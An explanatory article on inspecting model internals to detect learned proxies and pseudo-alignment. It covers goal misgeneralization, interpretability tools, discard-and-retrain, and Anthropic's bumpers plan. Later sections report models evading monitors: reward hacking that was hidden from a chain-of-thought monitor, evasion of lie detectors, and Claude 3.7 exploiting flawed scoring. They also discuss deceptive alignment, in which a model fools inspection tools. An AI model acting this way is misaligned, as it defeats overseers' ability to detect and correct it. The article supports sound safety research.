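# Inspecting a model's internals to check whether it learned a proxy

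## Proxies, pseudo-alignment and why test scores cannot settle the question

Inspecting a model's internals means studying the inner workings of a trained machine-learning model as well as its answers. One reason to do this is to find out whether the model learned the intended goal, which is what its makers wanted, or a proxy, which correlates with that goal in the training data but may not elsewhere. For example, an image classifier that correctly labels photographs of cows may be responding to the cow or, if most cows in its training photographs stood on grass, to the grass. In the second case, grass is a spurious feature, an input pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means.

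The problem comes from the way developers make such models. Instead of writing the rules by hand, they choose a numerical measure of success, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs score well on a large set of examples. Then they test the model on held-out examples, which usually come from the same source as the training examples. If cows stand on grass in both sets, a model that detects grass instead of cows passes both. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when many distinct settings of the weights reach equivalent held-out scores on the same data. They report that arbitrary training choices that don't change the test score can have substantial effects when the model is used in a new setting. When training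 is underspecified, a model's defects don't depend on the data alone. Two identically trained models can therefore have different defects, and a clean result for one is weak evidence about the other.

### The button and the lamp

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with a toy case. An agent learns in an environment where pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns the lamp on. The reward depends only on the lamp. An agent whose objective is to press the button and an agent whose objective is to keep the lamp on would both press the button as often as possible, so they would earn identical scores no matter how many trials were run in that environment.

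The ten-second delay is there for a reason. Because the reward arrives with the light and not with the press, the environment does contain enough information to show that the lamp is what counts. The training algorithm cannot use that information to choose between the two agents, since it compares candidates by what they do. In the paper's notation:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)], \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)]$$

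Here θ stands for the weights and π for the policy, the rule that maps situations to actions. The base objective is what training rewards, and the "mesa-objective" is what the model itself optimises. The mesa-objective affects which weights are selected only through the policy it produces, so any two mesa-objectives that produce the same policy in training score equally well.

In practice, the proxy and the goal need not tie exactly in training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work out how rare the cases that separate the two must be before training can miss them. In their example, a mouse searches for cheese that usually lies in the top-left corner of a maze, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". Suppose a share α of the training mazes separates the two goals, returns run from 0 to 1, and training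 may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in the ordinary mazes and at most 1 in each separating maze, so its average loss is at most α, and training may stop there if α is no larger than ε. For example, one separating maze in a hundred is too few to rule out the proxy if training may stop within two per cent of the best return. If a share β of the deployment mazes separates the goals, and pursuing the proxy can lose more than C in each of them, the policy's average return in deployment can fall short of the best by more than βC. The theorem shows that this can happen, but does not establish which policy a real training run would find.

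The same paper also offers a remedy that doesn't require inspecting the model's internals. Instead of maximising average return, training can minimise the largest shortfall in return that an adversary could cause by choosing the mazes. The adversary would move the cheese away from the corner for as long as the policy ignored it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy close to optimal on this measure stays close to optimal under any mixture of the available mazes. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind prevented the policy from learning the proxy more reliably than ordinary training did, though not always. The guarantee holds only if the mazes available for training include some that separate the cheese from the corner, and the reward is reliable in those mazes. Behaviour can therefore settle the question where developers can generate the right cases and mark them correctly,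 but other situations remain a problem.

One such situation arises when developers cannot check the answer to a question. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe an AI that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather, including whether the sun was shining. No instrument recorded sunshine, so developers cannot base their feedback directly on it. An honest agent reports its own best estimate, while a different agent gives whatever answer the evaluators would mark as true. The two can earn the same marks even if every evaluation during training is correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. The result is quite limited, because it does not establish how often training would go wrong.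 It also does not cover strategies that use the model's internals.

### Proxy pseudo-alignment and its forms

Hubinger and colleagues have a vocabulary for this, built around a particular kind of model. An optimiser, in their sense, is a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A learned model of this kind is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not robustly on other data. Proxy pseudo-alignment is the case in which the model's objective is a proxy. (The 2019 paper writes "proxy alignment"; it also lists models that hold only an approximation of the base objective, and models that behave well because of some error in their reasoning.)

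The proxy can relate to the intended goal in two main ways. In side-effect alignment, pursuing the proxy causes the intended result. For example, a cleaning robot that maximises the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor will leave clean floors and score well. If it gains a way to scatter the dust back onto the floor, it will do so in order to sweep again. In instrumental alignment, achieving the intended result raises the proxy. A robot that maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean the floor as long as the floor is the easiest source of dust, but once it comes across a potted plant, it may vacuum up the soil. The general definition also covers mixed cases, because it requires only that some third quantity raise both the proxy and the intended goal during training. A model that increases this quantity for the sake of the proxy then also serves the goal.

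A deceptively aligned model pursues a different goal but behaves the way training rewards, because it understands that training would otherwise change it. Deceptive alignment was hypothetical in 2019, and it requires its own conditions, such as the model having an objective that extends across updates to its weights.

Hubinger and colleagues classify deceptive alignment as a form of instrumental proxy alignment because good scores serve the model's other goal. That is consistent with their definitions, but it puts the dust-collecting robot in the same class as a model that has an incentive to hide. It is more useful here to reserve "proxy pseudo-alignment" for models that rely on a proxy without any intent to mislead. However, Hubinger points out in *More variations on pseudo-alignment* that such a model could become deceptive after deployment if it came across the right information.

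### Why training may favour proxies

If many objectives tie on the training score, something other than the score determines which one the model learns. Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect a proxy. The most straightforward is that many more objectives match the intended goal on the training data than match it everywhere. Training algorithms tend towards simple solutions, and with so many proxies available, at least one will probably be simpler than the intended goal.

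A model may also learn a proxy because it takes less computation to pursue. A model that pursued the intended goal directly would have to work out, each time it acted, which of the things in front of it serve that goal. Training can do that work in advance by building useful proxies into the model's objective. The paper illustrates this with evolution. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to reason that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain just avoids the table leg. Some developers penalise slow computation in the hope of preventing internal optimisers from forming, but if one forms anyway, the penalty makes a proxy more likely.

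Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add that a proxy may signal success more often than the goal does. In one of their maze tasks, agents earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each chest. The agents were trained in mazes with more chests than keys. When they were then placed in mazes with more keys than chests, they collected every key, although half of the keys were useless to them.

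Most of this rests on argument rather than measurement, and Hubinger and colleagues call their own work speculative. Proxies also may not be simpler than the intended goal. In a varied environment, a model might need a different proxy for each kind of situation, plus a rule for trading them off, and together these could take more space to specify than the goal itself. Pre-computation would still favour the proxies, because the model can act on them quickly. Which pressure is stronger presumably depends on the task and on how training penalises size and time.

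Agents have been known to learn proxies in practice since the early 2020s, and the standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels in which the coin, the only source of reward, always lay at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, which fits the idea that training misses cases that separate the proxy from the goal only when such cases are rare. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reproduced the failure and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find it wherever it was. A later paper on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how poorly a score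 indicates whether an agent is pursuing the coin. Its standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the difference may reflect nothing more than skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

### Classifiers and other models that do not optimise

Hubinger and colleagues define pseudo-alignment for models that are themselves optimisers, and they state that image classifiers generally are not. Training optimises a classifier, but the classifier does not itself run a search to meet an objective of its own. Calling the grass detector "pseudo-aligned" therefore extends the term to cover reliance on the wrong features.

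The extension is reasonable as far as the scores go. A cow detector and a grass detector score the same on the training photographs, just as the two button-pressing agents score the same in their environment, but the detectors give different answers for a photograph of a cow on a beach. Hubinger and colleagues draw this parallel, observing that there are many ways to classify training data well besides the one the programmers had in mind. Some of those ways depend on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but can reverse when the input changes too slightly for people to notice.

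Other parts of pseudo-alignment do not apply to classifiers. The cleaning robots fail by finding new ways to raise the proxy, whereas a classifier that relies on grass will mislabel the cow on the beach but will not seek out grass. The classifier also doesn't need the causal links that define the side-effect and instrumental forms, because a correlation between grass and cows in the photographs is enough. Deceptive alignment has no obvious counterpart in a model that pursues no objective. An inspector examining a classifier looks for a feature and its influence on the label, while one examining an optimiser looks for an objective, which may be much harder to recognise than a feature like grass.

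Agents like the one in CoinRun lie between the two. Its behaviour looks like the pursuit of a goal, but Langosco and colleagues state that such failures can occur without any internal optimiser and that their experiments do not demonstrate one. "Move right" therefore describes what the agent does. Hubinger drew this distinction in a later post, *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, which applies "inner alignment" only to models that optimise internally and "objective robustness" to any model whose apparent objective should stay in line with the one it was trained on.

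### Inspection tools

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The intermediate numbers are called activations. An inspection tool, also called a transparency or interpretability tool, is any method that draws evidence from a network's activations, weights or gradients. Gradients measure how much one quantity in the network changes when another changes slightly. Five inspection tools recur in work on proxies.

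A saliency map is a picture of which parts of an input most affected the output. The basic version shades each pixel according to the gradient of the output with respect to that pixel, which measures sensitivity to tiny changes in one particular image. It doesn't show which feature of a highlighted region mattered, such as its colour or outline, or what would happen if the object were removed. Langosco and colleagues made saliency maps for their CoinRun agent's critic, the component that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The maps highlighted the wall at the end of the level at least as much as the coin. But when the researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images, with and without a coin, the coin made no discernible difference. Someone with only the maps might have concluded that both the wall and the coin mattered.

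Feature visualisation works in the opposite direction. The researcher picks a part of the network, often a single unit, and an algorithm alters an image of random noise step by step until it activates that unit strongly. If the resulting picture resembles blades of grass, the unit may well be a grass detector. But the picture is an extreme case, so it does not show how the unit responds to ordinary photographs. If the unit responds to several unrelated things, the picture may show only one of them. It also does not show what later layers do with the unit's activation.

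A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property. The researcher records the activations for many inputs, notes whether each input has the property, and fits a weighted sum of the activations to predict it. The probe's accuracy on new inputs measures how well a weighted sum can recover the property. If the probe fails, the network may still encode the property in a way that no weighted sum can pick out.

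Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders don't require the researcher to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent the first network's activations with a few active units from a very large set, then reconstruct the original activations from those units. Its training penalises both reconstruction errors and having many units active at once. People then try to label each unit by looking at the inputs that activate it. The resulting list of candidate features has gaps because the reconstruction is never perfect and a feature of interest may have no unit of its own. The labels are also human guesses based on examples.

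Ablation means switching off part of a model to see whether the output depends on it. The researcher sets some activations to zero, or to their average over many inputs, and runs the model again. The change in the output measures dependence but doesn't reveal what the removed part represented, so researchers usually use another tool first to choose which part to remove. Ablation can hide a real dependence if another part of the model makes up for the loss. It can also make a part seem more important than it is, since the model may fail simply because the altered activations are unlike any that occurred in training.

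These tools differ most in whether they show that information is present in a model or that the model uses it. Suppose a tiny classifier's last layer holds two numbers, *a* for the outline of a cow and *g* for grass, and its score for "cow" is 3*a*. A probe for grass would succeed perfectly because the layer contains *g*, even though the score does not depend on it. If the score were 3*a* + 2*g* instead, the classifier would rely on the proxy, but the probe's result would be the same. Setting *g* to zero distinguishes the two classifiers, because the first score stays the same and the second drops by 2*g*. Probes, feature visualisation and sparse autoencoders therefore give evidence mainly about presence. Ablation and gradients give evidence about use, though gradients do so only for small changes.

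The inspection tool can have the same ambiguity as the training data. If every cow in the inspector's photographs stands on grass, a probe trained to find "cow" may detect *g* instead and still appear to succeed. The inspector needs photographs that show cows without grass or grass without cows, which the training set also lacked.

Whether a model uses a proxy also depends on which part of the model one examines. Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun critic gave its highest value estimates when the agent stood next to the end wall. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. If it had followed the critic's estimates, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. An inspector who had examined only the critic would have found a real proxy, the wall, but wrongly predicted where the agent would go.

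## The proposal to inspect a trained model and discard it if it learned a proxy

In the simplest version of this proposal, a developer trains a model and looks inside it for a harmful proxy before anyone relies on it. If the developer finds one, they discard the model and train another. Evan Hubinger described the idea in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which gives his interpretation of Olah's thinking. At the time, Olah led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. Olah called the benefit a "mulligan", a golf term for retaking a bad shot without a penalty.

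The second try is valuable because the makers of a cow detector that relies on grass would otherwise learn of the fault only when it mislabels animals in use. If they find the fault before then, they lose only one training run. Olah hoped developers would audit their systems continually as they built more capable ones, rather than leave inspection until the last moment. He also wanted tools that find problems reliably, and his team measured its progress with an "auditing game", in which one researcher plants a flaw in a network and another has to find it.

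The post adds the condition that the model must not be actively trying to deceive the tools. One proposal in Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) is to train an agent by rewarding its actions in an environment that favours honesty and cooperation, then check the finished agent with inspection tools and with inputs chosen to make it fail. Hubinger found it "quite plausible" that such checks could catch proxy pseudo-alignment but thought they were unlikely to catch deceptive alignment, because a deceptive model would try to trick the tools. He thought developers would probably have to build the checks into training to prevent deception from arising.

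This verdict was based on reasoning rather than an experiment. A model that relies on grass gains nothing by hiding that reliance, although its grass detector may still be hard to find because training happened to spread it over many units.

If a probe and an ablation show that the cow classifier relies on grass, the developer discards it. Training again on the same photographs might produce a different model, since D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found that arbitrary training choices can change what a model relies on without changing its score. But if grass is the easiest feature to learn, most runs will probably produce another model that relies on it, and the developer will have to change something, for instance by adding photographs of cows on beaches.

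### Finding a proxy and ruling one out

Hubinger's 2022 post *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* arranges the abilities that inspectors would need into eight levels of roughly increasing difficulty. A "tech tree" is a chart in strategy games that shows which technologies a player must develop before others. The post distinguishes inspecting a finished model, which is all that discard-and-retrain needs, from rewarding a model during training for being transparent. Training for transparency could make the inspector's job easier, but it also favors models that exploit any flaw in the developer's measure of transparency.

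The post also distinguishes best-case from worst-case transparency. In best-case work, researchers choose a piece of the model, often starting with the easiest to understand, and work out what it does, for example by showing that one unit responds to grass. In worst-case work, they check whether the model has some property anywhere in it, for example to establish that grass doesn't influence the classifier at all.

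A little notation shows why accepting a model is harder to justify than rejecting it. Let *c* range over the parts of the model and combinations of those parts, and let *U(c)* mean that *c* makes the output depend on grass. The two possible conclusions are then:

$$\text{reject: } \exists c\; U(c) \qquad\qquad \text{accept: } \forall c\; \neg U(c)$$

An inspector who finds a grass detector and shows by ablation that the classifier's score depends on it has established that the classifier relies on grass, even if the rest of the network is not understood. To conclude that the classifier does not rely on grass, the inspector would have to account for every part of the network, including parts that nobody has understood and effects that arise only when several parts interact. To conclude that it relies on no harmful proxy at all, the inspector would also have to rule out fences, blue sky, a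 photographer's watermark and other patterns that nobody has thought of.

This conclusion requires Hubinger's fourth level, "worst-case inspection transparency for non-deceptive models". At that level, inspectors could reliably determine whether any trained model that is not trying to evade their tools has a given property anywhere, including properties that people can recognise only when they see them. The tools would have to work on the models that normal training produces, but not on every possible model, and they wouldn't have to withstand training aimed at fooling them. In 2022, *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* reported very little progress at this level. It also notes that these tools work only if the model is not deceptive, and that they cannot establish whether it is. This limitation is probably harmless for an image classifier with no objective of its own, but it may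 not be for a capable agent.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can reach the fourth level. Olah was optimistic in 2019. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* reports that he thought people could, with enough work, translate a network into code that humans can follow, even if they had to examine every neuron and the code was as long as the Linux kernel. He also expected this to become easier for a while as models improved. He hypothesized that mediocre models use muddled concepts because they lack the capacity for better ones, and that stronger models use clearer concepts until they pass human level, when their concepts become alien.

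Examining every neuron has since turned out not to be enough. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote that when his colleagues moved from image models to language models, they found that most neurons were "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts". Sparse autoencoders partly untangled the mixture and yielded over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. But Amodei estimated that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would put the features found at about 3% of the total. Such a list can be very useful for finding a proxy, because common concepts such as grass are presumably among the first to appear on it, though it offers little support for the claim that no proxy exists. Amodei nonetheless hoped for a "brain scan" that would very probably catch a wide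 range of faults, and said Anthropic aimed to have tools that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Detecting most problems would still fall well short of what the fourth level requires.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that inspection will ever give strong assurance that a model lacks a particular mechanism. In his 2025 post *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, he asks how an inspector would know that they had not missed a deceptive mechanism, and whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model would be enough. He is writing about deception, but the same difficulty applies to a proxy, even if nothing is hiding it. One reader of the post suggested that an inspector who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, which would remove anything hidden in the rest without the inspector having to find it. Another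 reader replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50% of the small parts of models that they address, so very little of a useful model would be left.

### What it means for inspection to be independent

Inspection can still be worth doing even if it often misses proxies, provided that it catches some that behavioural tests miss. People therefore value it as an independent check. "Independent" can mean just that the evidence comes from activations and weights instead of answers. But two checks that use different evidence can still fail on the same models, so the value of adding inspection depends on whether the misses are statistically independent.

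Suppose that behavioural tests miss 20% of the models that rely on a proxy, and inspection misses 30% of them. The share that both checks miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{tests miss}) \times P(\text{inspection misses} \mid \text{tests miss}).$$

If the misses are independent, inspection misses 30% of the proxies that the tests missed, the same rate as for proxies in general, so 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of all proxies get through. If inspection misses every proxy that the tests miss, 20% get through, and inspection has added nothing even though it catches 70% of proxies when measured alone. If inspection is especially good at finding the proxies that tests miss, and overlooks only a tenth of those, 2% get through.

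Some of the overlap arises just because some proxies are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all proxies are subtle. Tests miss 35% of the subtle ones and 5% of the obvious ones, while inspection misses 50% and 10% respectively. The overall miss rates are still 20% and 30%, and the two checks' misses are independent within each group. But the share of proxies that both checks miss is now 9%, rather than the 6% you get by multiplying the overall rates, because a proxy that the tests miss is more likely to be subtle.

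The testers can also introduce the overlap. If they never thought of grass, they won't have photographed a cow on a beach for the tests or trained a probe for grass. Both checks would also fail if they relied on the same photographs and those showed cows only on grass. Inspection is most likely to add something when it doesn't depend on the testers' ideas or examples. For instance, feature visualisation may produce a picture of grass even if nobody thought to look for grass.

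Nanda's case for inspection rests on this kind of benefit. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* recommends inspection as a source of "de-correlated signal" within a portfolio of imperfect checks, and warns against treating it as the only trustworthy method. Researchers have to use models with known faults to measure how de-correlated the signal is. Measuring the miss rates of the tests and of inspection separately is not enough, because those rates are the same in the 6% case and the 20% case.

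### How far to trust a model that passes

Suppose that a tool catches 90% of the models that rely on a proxy and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. The chance that a model which passes relies on a proxy is not necessarily 10%, because it also depends on how often training produces models that rely on proxies.

If half of 1,000 training runs produce a model that relies on a proxy, the tool lets through 50 of the 500 bad models and 475 of the 500 good ones, so 9.5% of the models that pass rely on a proxy. If 99% of the runs produce such a model, the tool lets through 99 of the 990 bad models and, on average, 9.5 of the 10 good ones, so 91% of the models that pass rely on a proxy. The percentage is higher in the second case because there are far fewer good models, even though the tool is equally accurate in both.

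In general, if a share *r* of runs yields a proxy, the tool catches a share *d* of proxies and it wrongly rejects a share *f* of good models, then

$$P(\text{proxy} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{r(1-d)}{r(1-d) + (1-r)(1-f)}.$$

With *d* at 90% and *f* at 5%, this gives:

| Runs that yield a proxy | Accepted models that rely on one | Training runs needed, on average, per accepted model |
|---|---|---|
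| 10% | 1.2% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 9.5% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 49% | 5.4 |
| 99% | 91% | 9.2 |

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a 2025 post, gives the same rule in terms of odds, which makes it easier to work with. A pass multiplies the odds that the model is good by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*), which here is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. This raises the odds from 1:1 to 9.5:1 when half the runs are good, and from 1:99 to about 1:10 when one run in a hundred is good. If the tool flags proxies as often as it flags good models, the factor is 1 and a pass provides no information, however many models the developer has already rejected. If it flags proxies less often than good models, a pass lowers the odds that the model is good, and the developer would do better to keep the model from the first run.

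Several independent tools can compensate for a high rate of proxy learning, because the factors by which they raise the odds that a model didn't learn a proxy multiply. Three tools as good as this one would raise those odds by a factor of 857. Even if 99% of runs produced a model that relied on a proxy, only about 10% of the models that passed all three would rely on one. But the developer would need about 105 runs on average to get a single model through. That may be affordable for a small image classifier, but not for the largest models. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* supposes that each run costs ten billion dollars and that developers would abandon the approach after throwing away a few runs.

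All of these figures are based on assumed values of *d*, *f* and *r*. Researchers can estimate *d* and *f* by planting flaws in some models but not others, though planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than flaws that arise naturally in training. Researchers can't infer *r* from the test scores.

### Whether rejection selects for models that merely pass

Suppose a developer rejects nine models and keeps the tenth. The rejections may seem to have selected for a model that passes inspection rather than a good one. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it.

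In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025), Matt MacDermott argues that discarding and retraining does not have this effect. In his example, 10% of training ideas produce an aligned AI, meaning one that pursues what its makers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones. A developer picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it, and repeats this until a model passes. Aligned models that pass (0.1 × 0.9) are as common as misaligned models that pass (0.9 × 0.1), so the accepted model has a 50% chance of being aligned. The number of earlier failures doesn't change this chance, because earlier results don't influence later models.

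MacDermott contrasts this with adding a penalty to training whenever the model fails the test. He assumes that a small change to the weights can turn any misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes. Training would then probably make that change, and the chance of an aligned model would stay at about 10%. He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first to manage it really does speak French. Bob advertises the sentence and the prize on a poster, so whoever comes along looks up the translation.

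The argument is sound for the case it describes, but it relies on strong assumptions. MacDermott concedes that the method helps little when aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

The example also treats the share of good runs as known, but a developer usually has to guess it, and every rejection is evidence about it. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* makes this point against treating the runs as independent, since the same people usually devise all the training methods from the same ideas. Suppose a developer using the 90% tool thinks it equally likely that the training method yields proxies in half of its runs and that it yields them in 99%. If the first model passes, the chance that it relies on a proxy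 is 24%. If three models fail and the fourth passes, the chance is 57%, because the rejections suggest that the method is probably the worse one, and a passing model from that method is much more likely to rely on a proxy. For the same reason, the post recommends using failed runs to learn which training methods to abandon instead of drawing repeatedly from the same ones.

Real developers learn from failures, which brings back some of the original worry. A developer who finds a grass detector and adds photographs of cows on beaches has changed the training in response to the tool's output. If the new model passes, the change may have removed the reliance on grass or moved it to a part of the network where the tool doesn't detect it. Over many rounds of adjustment, the developer could unintentionally end up with a training method that tends to produce proxies the tool misses. MacDermott acknowledges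 that developers can overfit in this way, but replies that they already use held-out scores to guide their choices when building ordinary models, and that in practice this does far less damage than training on the held-out examples would.

Training directly on the tool's output applies much more pressure, because the training algorithm adjusts every weight, at every step, in whatever direction reduces what the tool detects. Suppose the tool reads only *a* and *g* in the earlier classifier, which scores "cow" as 3*a* + 2*g*, with *a* for outline and *g* for grass. A penalty on any use of *g* could lead the network to drop grass from its score, but it could just as well lead the network to copy grass into another number, *h*, and compute 3*a* + 2*h*. The tool would show the same improvement either way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, stated the objection in 2022: "Optimizing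 against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 review of this dispute, quotes Yudkowsky's sentence and describes an OpenAI experiment that supports it in a related setting. Baker and colleagues trained a language model on programming tasks while a monitor checked the model's written reasoning, or "chain of thought" (CoT), for signs of cheating. The model learned to keep cheating without making it obvious in its reasoning. Written reasoning is an output, not an internal activation, so the result applies only by analogy to tools that read a model's activations. For those tools, the review reports that training against a lie detector taught models to evade it in some conditions and made them honest in others. Honesty was more likely with stronger detectors and with limits on how far training could change the model.

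These findings don't rule out that training on a tool is sometimes worth the damage to it. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues for this using the odds rule. Training on the tool may lower the factor by which a pass raises the odds that a model is good, but it may also raise the odds before the test, and the developer should care about the product of the two. In MacDermott's example, 10% of models are aligned, and a pass multiplies the odds of 1:9 by 9, which makes them even. If training on the test made it worthless, the developer would still do better if that training raised the share of aligned models above 50%. An increase that large is much more plausible if the training steers the model early, before it is capable enough to find a way round the test, than if the test is easy to get round.

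Nanda makes a similar argument in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He notes that the training algorithm usually finds the easiest solution. If the model can do its task only by defeating the tool, the tool has to be very robust. But if there is an acceptable alternative, such as relying on the cow's outline, the tool only has to be harder to defeat than the alternative is to learn. He is more worried about developers who retrain a probe every hundred steps or so and keep training against it, because this could push the model towards representations that no probe can read. After training against a single fixed probe, a developer can probably fit a new one for the final check.

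Nanda's critics reply in the comments that training on what a tool finds inside the model could ruin that tool as a final check. If the bad signs vanish, the model may be fixed or may just have become unreadable, and the developer needs a tool that played no part in training to find out which. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes using some tools for training and keeping the rest in reserve, and points out that this works only if the reserved tools don't share the weaknesses of those used in training. A second linear probe for grass, fitted to the same photographs as the first, would be a poor reserve. Nanda also doubts the whole argument because nobody has yet settled whether inspection is useful as a final check at all. If it isn't, developers have less to lose by training on it.

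### The bumpers plan

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) sets out a plan for developing large models that includes discarding and retraining a model if it is found to be misaligned. The plan concerns systems of roughly human-expert ability and aims to catch misalignment of any kind, including a learned proxy. Its premise is that developers will not soon understand alignment well enough to get it right by design, but may be able to notice when they have got it wrong.

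Development starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text, and further training turns it into a helpful and honest assistant. At several points during this further training, the developers audit the model with many methods in parallel. If an audit finds a warning sign, they look for the cause, for instance in the training data or in a badly designed reward. They then rewind the training as far as necessary, change the apparent cause, and resume training. They repeat this until no warning signs remain, but if they keep failing in the same way, they change plans. They continue to monitor the model after release, and if a serious warning sign appears, they return to looking for the cause.

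Rewinding requires less retraining than the complete restart in Olah's version. The search for a cause also partly answers the objection about selection, because it aims to fix the source of the problem rather than the symptom that the audit detected. Anthropic gives a modest example from its own work, in which evaluations of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found that the model was exploiting flaws in the scoring of programming tasks. Adjustments to the training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

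The plan relies on what Anthropic calls "largely-independent" lines of defence. These include audits of the model's internals, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, prompts that take the model out of its usual role as an assistant, and monitoring of the model in use. These methods are likely to miss different things. For example, an audit may find a feature that no test input has triggered, and monitoring covers situations that testers didn't think of. Anthropic accepts that no single method will be reliable enough, but expects about half a dozen good ones together to catch any potentially catastrophic misalignment in the systems it has in mind.

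That expectation depends heavily on the word "largely". If six checks each missed 30% of misaligned models and the misses were independent, fewer than one misaligned model in a thousand would pass all six. But if 5% of misaligned models had faults that none of the six could detect, at least 5% would get through, and improving the checks on the other 95% would not reduce that 5%. Anthropic acknowledges that the checks' failures may be correlated and proposes to look for overlap by testing the checks on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned.

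Anthropic also concedes that each round of rewinding and retraining puts some selection pressure on the checks. With a full set of excellent checks, it thinks it plausible that developers could repeat the process thousands of times without seriously weakening them. With only two or three checks, a handful of rounds could produce a misaligned model that passes. These figures are estimates, and Anthropic notes that they depend on how likely one thought misalignment was to begin with. To test the checks as a set, it proposes that a team with full knowledge of them try to build a misaligned model that passes them all. A success would show where the checks need work, but a failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because the team can try only a few of the many ways a model could be misaligned.

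## Image classifiers and the features that humans can and cannot see

An inspector has to recognise a proxy to reject a model for relying on it. Grass is easy to recognise, but image classifiers also respond to patterns that people cannot see. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer, often with high confidence. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these alterations work because they change patterns that do predict the label in ordinary photographs. If so, a classifier can do well on new photographs while relying on patterns that its makers would never recognise.

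### Useful features and robust features

The paper defines its terms for the simplest case, in which every image *x* has a label *y* of +1 or −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is "ρ-useful", for some ρ above 0, if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho.$$

The left-hand side is the label times the feature, averaged over the data. Suppose a "furriness" feature is always +1 or −1 and matches the label for 80% of images. The product is +1 for those images and −1 for the others, so the average is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and furriness is 0.6-useful.

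A useful feature is also "γ-robustly useful", for some γ above 0, if it still predicts the label after an adversary has changed every image in the worst way allowed:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

Here Δ(*x*) is the set of changes that the adversary may make to image *x*. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Ilyas and colleagues mostly allow changes of size up to 0.5. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the picture's 3,072 colour values. Each value runs from 0 to 1, so a change of size 0.5, if spread evenly, moves each value by less than 0.01.

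A useful feature is non-robust if it fails the second condition for every γ ≥ 0, which means the adversary can make it point to the wrong class on average. For example, if tiny changes could flip furriness in half of the images where it matches the label, it would match in only 40% of images, and the average would fall from 0.6 to −0.2.

Standard training rewards any feature that helps to predict the label, so it does not distinguish between the two kinds of feature. In adversarial training, the algorithm looks at each step for the allowed change to each training image that most increases the classifier's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed images. This does distinguish between the two kinds, because relying on a feature that those changes can reverse now raises the error.

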